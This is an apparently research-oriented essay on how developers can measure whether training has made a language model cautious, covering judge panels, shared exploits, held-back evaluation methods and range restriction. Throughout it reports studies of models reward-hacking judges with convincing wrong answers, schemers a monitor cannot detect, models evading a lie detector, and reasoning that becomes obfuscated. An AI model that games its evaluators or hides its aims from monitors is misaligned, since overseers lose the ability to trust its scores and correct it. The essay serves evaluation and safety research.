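How the model is trained also matters. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned 3.4% of the time when they trained only a small set of added parameters, and 0.3% of the time when they adjusted all the parameters on the same data. They suggest that a broad change of character is a shortcut, and that a model with enough capacity to learn the narrow task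 directly doesn't need it. Premise 4 may therefore favor the trait when capacity is scarce and the patchwork when it is plentiful. But adjusting all the parameters on openly bad medical advice did produce broad misalignment, in more than 20% of answers, so this isn't a general rule. The study covers one family of models, and some of its results come from single training runs.

### How much the number of methods helps

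In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) analyze a single metric and remark that several metrics behave similarly. A simple model shows how far this is true. Suppose that training changes each of k methods' scores by:

change in score i = T + a × s + b × pᵢ

Here T is the change in the trait, s is the change in an exploit that works on every method, and pᵢ is the change in an exploit that works only on method i. The numbers a and b are the strengths of the shared and private exploits. The reward is the average score, which changes by:

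T + a × s + (b/k) × (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ)

Training can't move the model without limit, so hold the total squared movement, T² + s² + p₁² + … + pₖ², fixed. The reward then rises most when each quantity moves in proportion to its coefficient. For every 1 that the trait moves, the shared exploit moves a and each private exploit moves b/k. Multiplying each movement by its coefficient gives its contribution to the reward:

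- the trait: 1
- the shared exploit: a²
- all the private exploits together: k × (b/k)² = b²/k

The trait's share of the gain is therefore:

share = 1 / (1 + a² + b²/k)

The table uses a = 1 and b = 2, and fixes the total squared movement at 6 to keep the first row simple.

| Methods | Trait's share of the gain | Rise in every score | Rise in the trait | Rise in the shared exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
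| 1 | 17% | 6.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 25% | 4.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 33% | 4.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 45% | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Adding methods helps. With four methods, the scores rise less than with one, but the trait rises 41% more. Using private exploits raises the reward less, so some of the movement goes into the trait instead. An equal amount goes into the shared exploit, so the trait's share can't exceed 50% here, however many methods the developer adds. Rewarding the lowest score instead of the average gives the same result, because the best solution raises all the scores equally.

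The size of the shared exploit, a, matters more than the number of methods. With four methods, halving a raises the trait's share from 33% to 44%, and adding twelve more methods has the same effect. Including a method that doesn't respond to the trait lowers the trait's share. If the trait raises only three of the four scores, its coefficient in the average falls to 3/4 and its share to 22%. Removing the fourth method brings the share up to 30%. A developer whose questionnaire doesn't respond to caution would therefore do better to leave the questionnaire out of the reward.

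The model assumes that the exploits are equally strong on every method, that effects add up, and that the trait and the exploits can change separately. Its most important assumption is that they are equally easy to change. If each unit of squared movement in the trait costs c times as much as in an exploit, the share becomes:

share = 1 / (1 + c × (a² + b²/k))

With four methods, the share is 11% when the trait is four times as hard to learn as the exploits, and 67% when it is a quarter as hard. With one method, the share is 44% when the trait is a quarter as hard to learn, which is higher than with four methods when the trait and the exploits are equally hard. Nobody has measured c for caution. Claims of care are probably easier to learn than care itself, but a model that already has some tendency to be careful might need only a small change to show it more often.

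### Panels of judges

Researchers first studied this problem with reward models, which are trained on people's preferences to score answers. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) trained language models against groups of reward models. The groups worked better than single reward models, especially when their members were trained separately from the start, not just in the final stage. But the language models could still exploit some mistakes that all the members shared. Much of the later work that *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews reduced the computing resources such groups need, for example by giving one model several scoring components or averaging the parameters of several models.

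Work from 2026 shows more exactly what a panel can and can't correct. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula for the error of a panel's average score. If each of J judges has an error variance of σ², and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, then:

variance of the panel's error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

Using J judges divides the private part of the error by J but does not reduce the shared part, just as adding methods shrinks b² but not a² in the model above. When Afrin and Shihab measured panels of four judges, each panel was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. This implies a correlation of roughly .56, and at that correlation no number of judges would be equivalent to more than 1.8 independent ones. The true correlation may be lower, because the study used another judge as the standard of quality, and that judge's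 mistakes look like an error that the whole panel shares.

They also tested panels by having a program pick the highest-scoring of 32 answers to a mathematics problem. Panels of five overstated the quality of the chosen answer less than single judges did, and raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points. No more complex way of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the gain might be different with a better model.

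Afrin and Shihab also prove that judges' scores can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge gives one extra point to answers that claim to be careful. Those answers may really be one point better, or every judge may overrate them by one point. The scores are identical in both cases, so a developer can't tell which is true by analyzing the scores or the disagreement between judges. That requires outside evidence or an assumption about the errors.

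Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small model on school mathematics with four judges' average score as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising, as had happened with a single judge. The model had found templates that most of the judges rated highly. With a single judge, the exploits included phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer." Giving that judge the true answer for just 1% of the training prompts largely prevented the collapse. When the trait being trained is caution, a small number of carefully checked human ratings might partly prevent a similar collapse.

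Models can also learn to fool better judges. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments in which models exploited judges that scored answers without reasoning first, whatever the judges' size. When the judges did reason first, training produced answers that also fooled the stronger judge that the researchers used as their standard.

### More convincing wrong answers

Zhou (2026) ran the most thorough test of a panel in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. A model with 4 billion parameters answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then trained it to favor the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its accuracy low, and checked its answers against an answer key.

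After two passes of training, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth hardly changed, so the judge's reward caused the inflation. The accepted wrong answers were shorter than before and neatly structured, but contained arithmetic errors.

Other judges, none of which were used in the training, also accepted more of the wrong answers. The table gives results from one training run.

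| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the model's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of the first three, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

After training, the panel was barely stricter than Llama alone. If the three judges had erred independently, the panel would have accepted 47% of the wrong answers. Across three training runs, the panel's average rose from 44% to 65%.

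Zhou then used the panel as the reward, which is joint optimization with three judges. Accuracy didn't change, but the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The 14-billion-parameter judge, which wasn't part of the reward, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%. After training against a single judge, it had accepted only 77%. The 85% and 77% figures come from different sets of questions, but they suggest that training against the panel favored errors that fool judges in general.

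### Why combining judges didn't help

Zhou explains this with a proof about judges that all respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers look implausible, and each judge accepts 10% of these. The other half look plausible, and each judge accepts 90% of those. Each judge accepts half of the wrong answers overall. If three judges were independent, all three would accept 12.5% of the wrong answers (.5³). But all three judges here accept 36.5% of them, or (.1³ + .9³)/2, because they tend to accept the same answers.

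If training makes all the wrong answers plausible, the panel accepts .9³, or 73%, of them. Other ways of combining the verdicts are no better at preventing this. More plausible answers are provably at least as likely to pass as less plausible ones under majority votes, unanimous votes and any other rule where an extra acceptance never turns an acceptance into a rejection.

The proof assumes that one signal raises every judge's chance of accepting. This is reasonable for three language models reading the same solution, but it may not hold for a judge and a card game, since a plausible tone doesn't change how many cards a model turns over. Zhou's panel therefore tests joint optimization under unfavorable conditions, because its methods differ little except in which model does the scoring.

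The size of the problem also depended on how often the model was wrong, because the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason step by step, its accuracy was 84% and the gap was only about 9 percentage points. A developer training a reckless model to be cautious probably starts with many bad answers, which leave plenty of room for exploits. In a repeat of the experiment with Gemma as both model and judge, the acceptance rate was inflated in three of five training runs.

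Zhou repaired the judge by making it write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, and accept only a match. It then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was only told to solve the problem itself. The judge could solve these problems all along, but seeing an answer first had influenced its own solution. A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so it can accept wrong answers on at most the share of problems it gets wrong itself, here 7%.

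Zhou also used a stricter version as the reward, having the judge solve each problem without seeing the model's answer. During training, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model didn't become more accurate. This method also needs a competent judge. On programming problems, committing to a solution first made a judge with 1.7 billion parameters slightly worse and one with 8 billion better.

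A caution judge could work similarly by writing down what a careful agent would do in a situation before it reads what the model did. Zhou leaves the handling of answers without an exact match for future work, and two cautious plans may differ for good reasons. A model's claims that it was careful should still influence such a judge less. The judge would keep any mistake in its own idea of caution, and the model trained on its judgments would learn that mistake.

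### What agreement shows after joint training

Training a model on all the methods at once reduces how much it gains from exploits that work on only one of them. In the numerical model, these exploits account for 67% of the gain when training uses one method and 33% when it uses four. Shared exploits remain, and so does the patchwork, which can satisfy all the tests without changing the model's behavior in situations that don't resemble any of them.

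Agreement between the methods is weaker evidence of the trait after this training. Without this training, the methods' separate errors rarely line up, so when several methods agree, the likely reasons are the trait and errors that the methods share. Joint training adds another cause, because the same reward strengthens exploits of every method and the scores rise together even when the exploits are unrelated.

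In the numerical model with four methods, every score rises by 4.2 when the trait can change and still rises by 3.5 when it can't. In both cases, a developer who plotted the scores during training would see all four rise together, and the scores would be highly correlated across the saved versions of the model.

The loss of evidence can be large. In the earlier example, four methods with independent errors together pass only 1 in 10,000 incautious models. If they also pass half of all cautious models, then before training a cautious model is 5,000 times as likely to pass all four as an incautious one (.5 against .0001). If the developer trains on the four scores until the model passes, nearly every model will pass, cautious or not, and the ratio falls to about 1. The developer's confidence should then depend almost entirely on how often this kind of training produces caution, which the developer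 can't learn from the four scores. Finding out would require a method held back from training.

Disagreement between the methods loses less of its value as evidence than agreement does. If the card count hasn't changed after hundreds of rounds that gave more reward for fewer cards, the training has failed on at least that measure, and high scores on the other three methods shouldn't reassure anyone.

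## Keeping a method out of training and comparing before with after

A method that the developer keeps out of training and uses only to check the result can still show whether a model has become cautious. Testing with a measure and training on it can produce very different models, even though both favor models that score well.

### Testing a model and training it to pass

The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an example by the researcher Matt MacDermott. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.) In it, a developer has a long list of ideas for training a model, and 10% of them produce an aligned model, one that pursues the goals its developer intended. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. A small change to a failing misaligned model would make it pass.

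Suppose the developer tries 100 of these ideas and discards every model that fails. About 9 of the 10 aligned models pass, and so do about 9 of the 90 misaligned ones, so about half of the remaining models are aligned. Now suppose the developer instead trains the models with a penalty for failing the test. A misaligned model that would have failed needs only a small change to pass, and training makes that change. All 100 models pass, but still only 10 are aligned. This is the worst case, since the penalty might also make some models aligned.

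Discarding a model and starting again doesn't change the test's error rates, but training on the test's results raises the share of misaligned models that pass. The table adds a second test with the same error rates.

| What the developer does | Aligned models left | Misaligned models left | Share aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discards failures on one test | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Discards failures on two tests with independent errors | 8.1 | 0.9 | 90% |
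| Discards failures on two tests with identical errors | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Trains on one test | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Trains on one test, then discards failures on a second with independent errors | 9 | 9 | 50% |

A second test that makes the same errors as the first adds no information. If half of the models that pass the first test are aligned, and the second test passes 90% of those but only 50% of the misaligned ones, then 64% of the models that pass both tests are aligned.

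The example also assumes that the training ideas succeed or fail independently, but they may not, since the same people probably thought of them all. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the ideas work or that none do, which keeps the average at 10%. A developer who keeps restarting until a model passes one test will end up with an aligned model 69% of the time in the first case and never in the second, or about 35% of the time overall. A long series of failures should make the developer suspect that none of the ideas work, because a pass takes about ten attempts on average in that case, compared with four if 20% of them work.

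### When a measure is better used in training

Starting over after a failed test is expensive. In MacDermott's example, 18% of models pass the test, so the developer needs between five and six training runs on average to get a passing model. With two independent tests, the average is eleven. A developer who can afford only one run learns from a failed test that the model is probably bad, but has no other model to use.

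Training on the measure might also make more models aligned in the first place, which is the main reply to MacDermott. Bayes' rule shows how large this effect has to be:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × (share of aligned models that pass ÷ share of misaligned models that pass)

The odds that a model is aligned start at 1 to 9, and passing the test multiplies them by 0.9/0.1, or 9, which makes them even. If training on the test lets every model pass, the multiplier falls to 1. Training then does better than discarding the models that fail only if it raises the odds more than ninefold, making more than half of the models aligned. With a poor test that 60% of aligned models and 30% of misaligned models pass, training would only have to more than double the odds, though such a test may also guide training poorly.

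*When should we train against a scheming monitor* adds the models that a test can never catch. It concerns scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. In its example, 30% of possible models are aligned, 60% are schemers that a monitor can detect, and the remaining 10% are schemers that it can't. If training removes only the detectable schemers, 75% of the remaining models are aligned, but the share of undetectable schemers has risen from 10% to 25%. Discarding every detected schemer and starting again has the same effect. To keep the share of undetectable schemers from rising, training has to multiply the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers by at least:

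1 + (share of detectable schemers ÷ share of aligned models) = 1 + .6/.3 = 3

The post finds little evidence that training generalizes so well, and concludes that the developer in this example should not train on the monitor. Avoiding this matters most when an undetected schemer would do far more damage than a detected one, which the developer can shut down.

Experiments suggest that the effect of training on a measure depends largely on the measure's quality. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes work by the research group FAR in which the reward depended partly on a lie detector that used the model's activations. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, reinforcement learning produced models that evaded it and lied more than 85% of the time. With a detector that caught more than about 80%, or a strong penalty for drifting from the original model, the models lied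 less than 25% of the time. The essay tentatively favors training on some measures and keeping others for evaluation.

The drawback of holding back a method is that the model never learns from it. In the numerical model of joint training, where each method has its own exploit and all the methods share another, going from four trained methods to three lowers the trait's share of the gain from 33% to 30% and makes the trait rise about 5% less. That seems a small loss for an independent check. The loss would be larger if the held-back method were the only one that detected a common fault, such as deleting files without asking, because the developer would then find the fault after training instead of preventing it.

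### How repeated selection uses up a held-back method

MacDermott's 50% holds however many attempts the developer makes, as long as each is a new, unrelated idea. But developers usually adjust whatever worked last time. Suppose the developer varies the recipes of the 18 models that passed, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned. If each new model inherits its parent's alignment or misalignment and its ability to pass, all the new models pass and half are aligned, so running the test again adds no information.

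Statisticians have studied a related problem with held-back data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, warned that analysts who choose each new hypothesis after seeing earlier results can easily overfit the data they set aside as a check. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, separate three reasons why a developer might accept a change that doesn't help. The best of several candidates usually scored well partly by luck, repeated testing makes it more likely that some change will pass by chance, and earlier results on the same test influence later candidates. Using new test data in each round would remove only the third.

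Sun and colleagues had a language model improve a program that classifies types of forest. In each of 200 rounds, the model proposed up to eight changes, and the simplest rule kept whichever raised the score most on a fixed set of 2,000 examples. Over 30 runs, this rule accepted about 390 changes, of which 75 were useless or harmful when tested on 50,000 other examples. With a fixed set five times as large, it still accepted 71 bad changes. Under another rule, the model was told only which change had been accepted, and changes needed stronger evidence as the search went on. This rule accepted no bad changes, and the final program was about as good.

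Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, calculate how quickly a test wears out when the developer learns only whether each new version beats the best so far:

margin of error = √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of test examples, δ is the accepted chance that the margin is wrong, and N is the number of sequences of yes-or-no answers that could have led to the current version. With 5,000 examples and up to 50 attempts, the margin is 2.4 percentage points for the first version. For the seventh improvement there are about 14 million possible sequences, so the margin rises to 4.7 points. In their experiments, AI agents that received only yes-or-no answers found models as good as those found by agents that received full scores.

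In practice, reusing a held-out test often inflates its scores only slightly. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and compared choosing the training settings on a separate validation set with choosing them on the test set itself. Using the test set reliably inflated the scores, but in 20 of the 24 combinations of model type and benchmark in their main results, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The ranking of the models barely changed. In the forest experiment, too, the fixed set overstated a gain of 7 percentage points by only 0.4 points. The inflation can be larger when the aim is to raise the score by any means. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the score at all costs, 38 of 102 saved versions scored over 10% better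 on that data than on data the agents had never seen.

These results are less reassuring for trait measurements. They concern luck with a particular sample of examples, which a new sample from the same source can expose. If a judge gives credit for mere claims of care, new prompts won't expose the error, and such claims become a little more common each time the developer keeps the version the judge prefers. A held-back trait measure may therefore become unreliable sooner than these studies suggest.

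A held-out method can also become less reliable without anyone deciding to use it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) notes that popular benchmarks are more likely to end up in training data, and the same could happen to a published questionnaire. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers can apply training pressure to properties they meant to hold out, and then trust evaluations that mislead them. For example, training on scenarios that resemble the staged temptations in safety tests might teach a model to recognize the tests. A developer who wants to preserve a method should probably decide in advance how often to use it, and keep its detailed results from the people who adjust the training.

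### A before-and-after comparison

With one method held back, the developer can ask what a gain on the trained method consists of. This takes measurements on both sides of the training, and of more than one trait:

1. Before training, score the model on caution by every method, and score at least two traits that the training won't target, such as warmth and honesty.
2. Train several copies of the model on one method's score for caution. Train other copies for equally long on something unrelated, as a control.
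3. Score all the copies again by every method, using new questions and tasks of the same kinds.
4. For each score, subtract the average change in the control copies from the average change in the trained copies. Divide the result by the score's standard deviation across versions of the model before training, so that a questionnaire and a card count have the same unit.

The controls are needed because almost any further training can change a score. For example, post-training as a whole made most models describe themselves as warmer.

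The numbers in the next table are invented. The developer has trained the model on a judge's ratings of caution and kept counts of the model's behavior out of training for all three traits. For caution, the count might be the share of the model's choices that are cautious; for warmth, how often it asks how an upset user is doing; and for honesty, how many of a drug's side effects it mentions. Each column shows one possible pattern of results, in standard deviations.

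| Change after training (invented figures) | Real change | General polish | Gain confined to the trained method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution, judge rating (trained) | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Caution, counted behavior | +0.9 | +0.7 | 0.0 |
| Warmth, judge rating | +0.1 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Warmth, counted behavior | 0.0 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| Honesty, judge rating | +0.2 | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| Honesty, counted behavior | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
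| Counted caution minus the average of the other two counts | +0.85 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

The trained score rises by 1.5 in every column, so it can't distinguish the patterns. The held-back count for caution separates the last column from the other two, but it can't separate real change from general polish, because a model that has become better at everything a good assistant does also makes more cautious choices. Only the traits that nobody targeted distinguish those two, so the last row subtracts them. This applies Campbell and Fiske's relative validity to changes instead of correlations.

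General polish can be an improvement, as it is in this example, but the developer shouldn't credit the training with teaching caution in particular. A gain in one trait should also come with some gain in related traits. If caution and honesty correlated .4 across versions before training, a rise of one standard deviation in caution would go with a rise of roughly .4 standard deviations in honesty, and only a larger rise in honesty would suggest polish.

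People coached for intelligence tests show something like the third pattern. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) reports that people who practice parts of an IQ test do better on those parts, but the test then becomes less predictive of how they do on other tasks. According to the article, the problem will probably be worse for language models, because developers can fit a model to a test far more thoroughly than a tutor can prepare a student.

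A held-back score that doesn't move is harder to interpret, because the trait may not have changed or the method may be too insensitive to show it. If a score correlates .35 with caution, about what the weak agreement between self-report and the card task suggested, then a rise of one standard deviation in caution should raise the score by only .35 standard deviations. If the change in score varies by one standard deviation between trained copies, the developer would need about 33 copies for a gain of .35 to equal two standard errors, compared with about 8 for a score that correlates .7 with caution. Few developers will train 33 copies of a large model, though longer tests would reduce the number needed if most of the variation is measurement error.

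### Why correlations can fade near the ceiling

The developer could instead recompute the 1959 matrix after training and see whether the methods still agree. The correlations can fall even when the training has worked perfectly, because it may leave few differences between models. If every version now scores between 90 and 95 out of 100 for caution, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and the correlation with scores from any other method will be low.

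This is the restriction of range that Campbell and Fiske warned about, and it is common with entrance examinations. A university sees later grades only for the applicants it admitted, who all did well on the examination. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an examination by how well it ranks the admitted students. In one of the paper's simulations, a test correlated .57 with success among all 1,000 applicants but only .37 among the 20% admitted, partly because admission also depended on school grades.

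Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the standard formula for recovering the full correlation from the restricted one. Turned around, it predicts how far a correlation will fall:

restricted correlation = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Here r is the correlation before the restriction, and u is the new standard deviation of the restricted score divided by the old one. Suppose a judge's rating and a count of cautious choices correlated .6 before training, and training shrinks the spread of the ratings to 35% of what it was. The numerator is .35 × .6 = .21, and the denominator is √(.64 + .044), or about .83. The correlation falls to about .25, although the relationship between the two scores hasn't changed.

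Comparisons of language software show similar drops. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) reports that for English to Kazakh, the correlation between the automatic translation score BLEU and human ratings fell from .85 to .58 once systems with outlying human ratings were removed. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020), automatic scores for summaries lost their correlation with human judgments on two datasets as the comparison narrowed to the best systems, and some correlations became negative. The formula can shrink a correlation but can't reverse its sign, so the negative correlations must come from chance or from a different relationship among good systems. On another dataset, several scores correlated more strongly with human judgments among the top systems.

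The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line and that the errors are equally large at every level. Both assumptions are doubtful near the highest possible score. The formula also assumes that the restriction only removed part of the range, but training may have changed what the score measures. A developer can still use the prediction as a reference point. The smaller spread is enough to explain a fall from .6 to .25, but a fall to zero might need another explanation. With 25 versions of a model, the 95% interval around a correlation of .25 runs from about −.16 to .59, so the comparison will rarely be conclusive.

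The slope is a better statistic than the correlation. It gives the average difference in the count for each point of difference in the rating, and under the same assumptions a smaller spread of ratings doesn't change it. If both scores had a standard deviation of 1 before training, the slope was .6 and stays .6 when the correlation falls to .25. A much flatter slope would suggest that a point on the judge's scale no longer means as much. But the estimate becomes less precise as the spread shrinks, so the developer may also need tasks hard enough that the trained models differ again.

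### Which method to hold back

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* treats holding a method out of training as a matter of degree, which depends on how much the method's failures overlap with those of the methods used in training. If a developer trains on one judge and holds back another that makes the same mistakes, very little has been held back. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* points out that two measures can be related in different ways, either by sharing blind spots from the start or by deteriorating together when training targets one of them.

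Training can affect even a measure that was never part of the reward. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that models trained only to produce safe-looking answers can also start to write safe-looking reasoning, which makes the reasoning less useful as a check.

Suppose the developer in the numerical model of joint training trains on three methods and holds back a fourth. The three methods share one exploit, and each also has one of its own. The table gives the rise in each method's score when the trait can change and when it can't.

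| Score | Trait can change | Trait can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Each trained method | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Held-back method that shares the common exploit | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Held-back method that doesn't | 1.3 | 0 |

When a held-back method has the common exploit, its score rises by 1.6 even if the trait hasn't changed, and a developer could easily mistake that for a modest real improvement. The unrelated method's score rises less when the training works, but it doesn't rise at all when the training fails.

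This advantage can outweigh a lot of noise. In the earlier example, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models passed the first test. If that test was a judge's rating, the developer can check those models with a second judge or with a count of choices in a task. The second judge passes 95% of aligned models and only 10% of misaligned ones overall, but it passes 60% of the misaligned models that fooled the first judge. The count is much less accurate, passing 70% of aligned models and 30% of misaligned ones, but its errors are independent of the judges' errors. Of the models that pass the second judge, 61% are aligned, compared with 70% of those that pass the count. The count also discards more of the aligned models, so the developer needs extra training runs. More tasks would make the count more accurate, but more prompts wouldn't correct an error that the two judges share.

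A method whose errors are unrelated to those of the other methods is a useful check only if it also responds to the trait, which a coin flip, for example, does not. Before training, the developer should test the method on models deliberately made reckless or careful, and hold it back only if it tells them apart. Repeating this test after training on a judge, with models trained equally long on that judge, would also show whether the held-back method works less well than before.

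For a developer who trains on a judge's ratings, counted behavior is usually the best method to keep out of training, because it shares the fewest causes of error with a judge. The tasks used to count behavior should resemble the work the model will do. Human ratings are a weaker check, because people read the same answers as the judge. If the reward has to include counted behavior, a sensible alternative is to keep out a judge that rates everyday answers, preferably one that commits to its own answer first, as in Zhou's experiment.

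A developer can keep activation readings partly out of training by training on a reading along one fixed direction and building a new direction afterward for the check. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* predicts that this will work fairly well. However, both readings come from the same model, and if the same judge selected the examples for both directions, the new one may repeat the old one's mistake. Self-report is the easiest method to keep out of training, but it was a poor guide to traits such as guardedness even before training.
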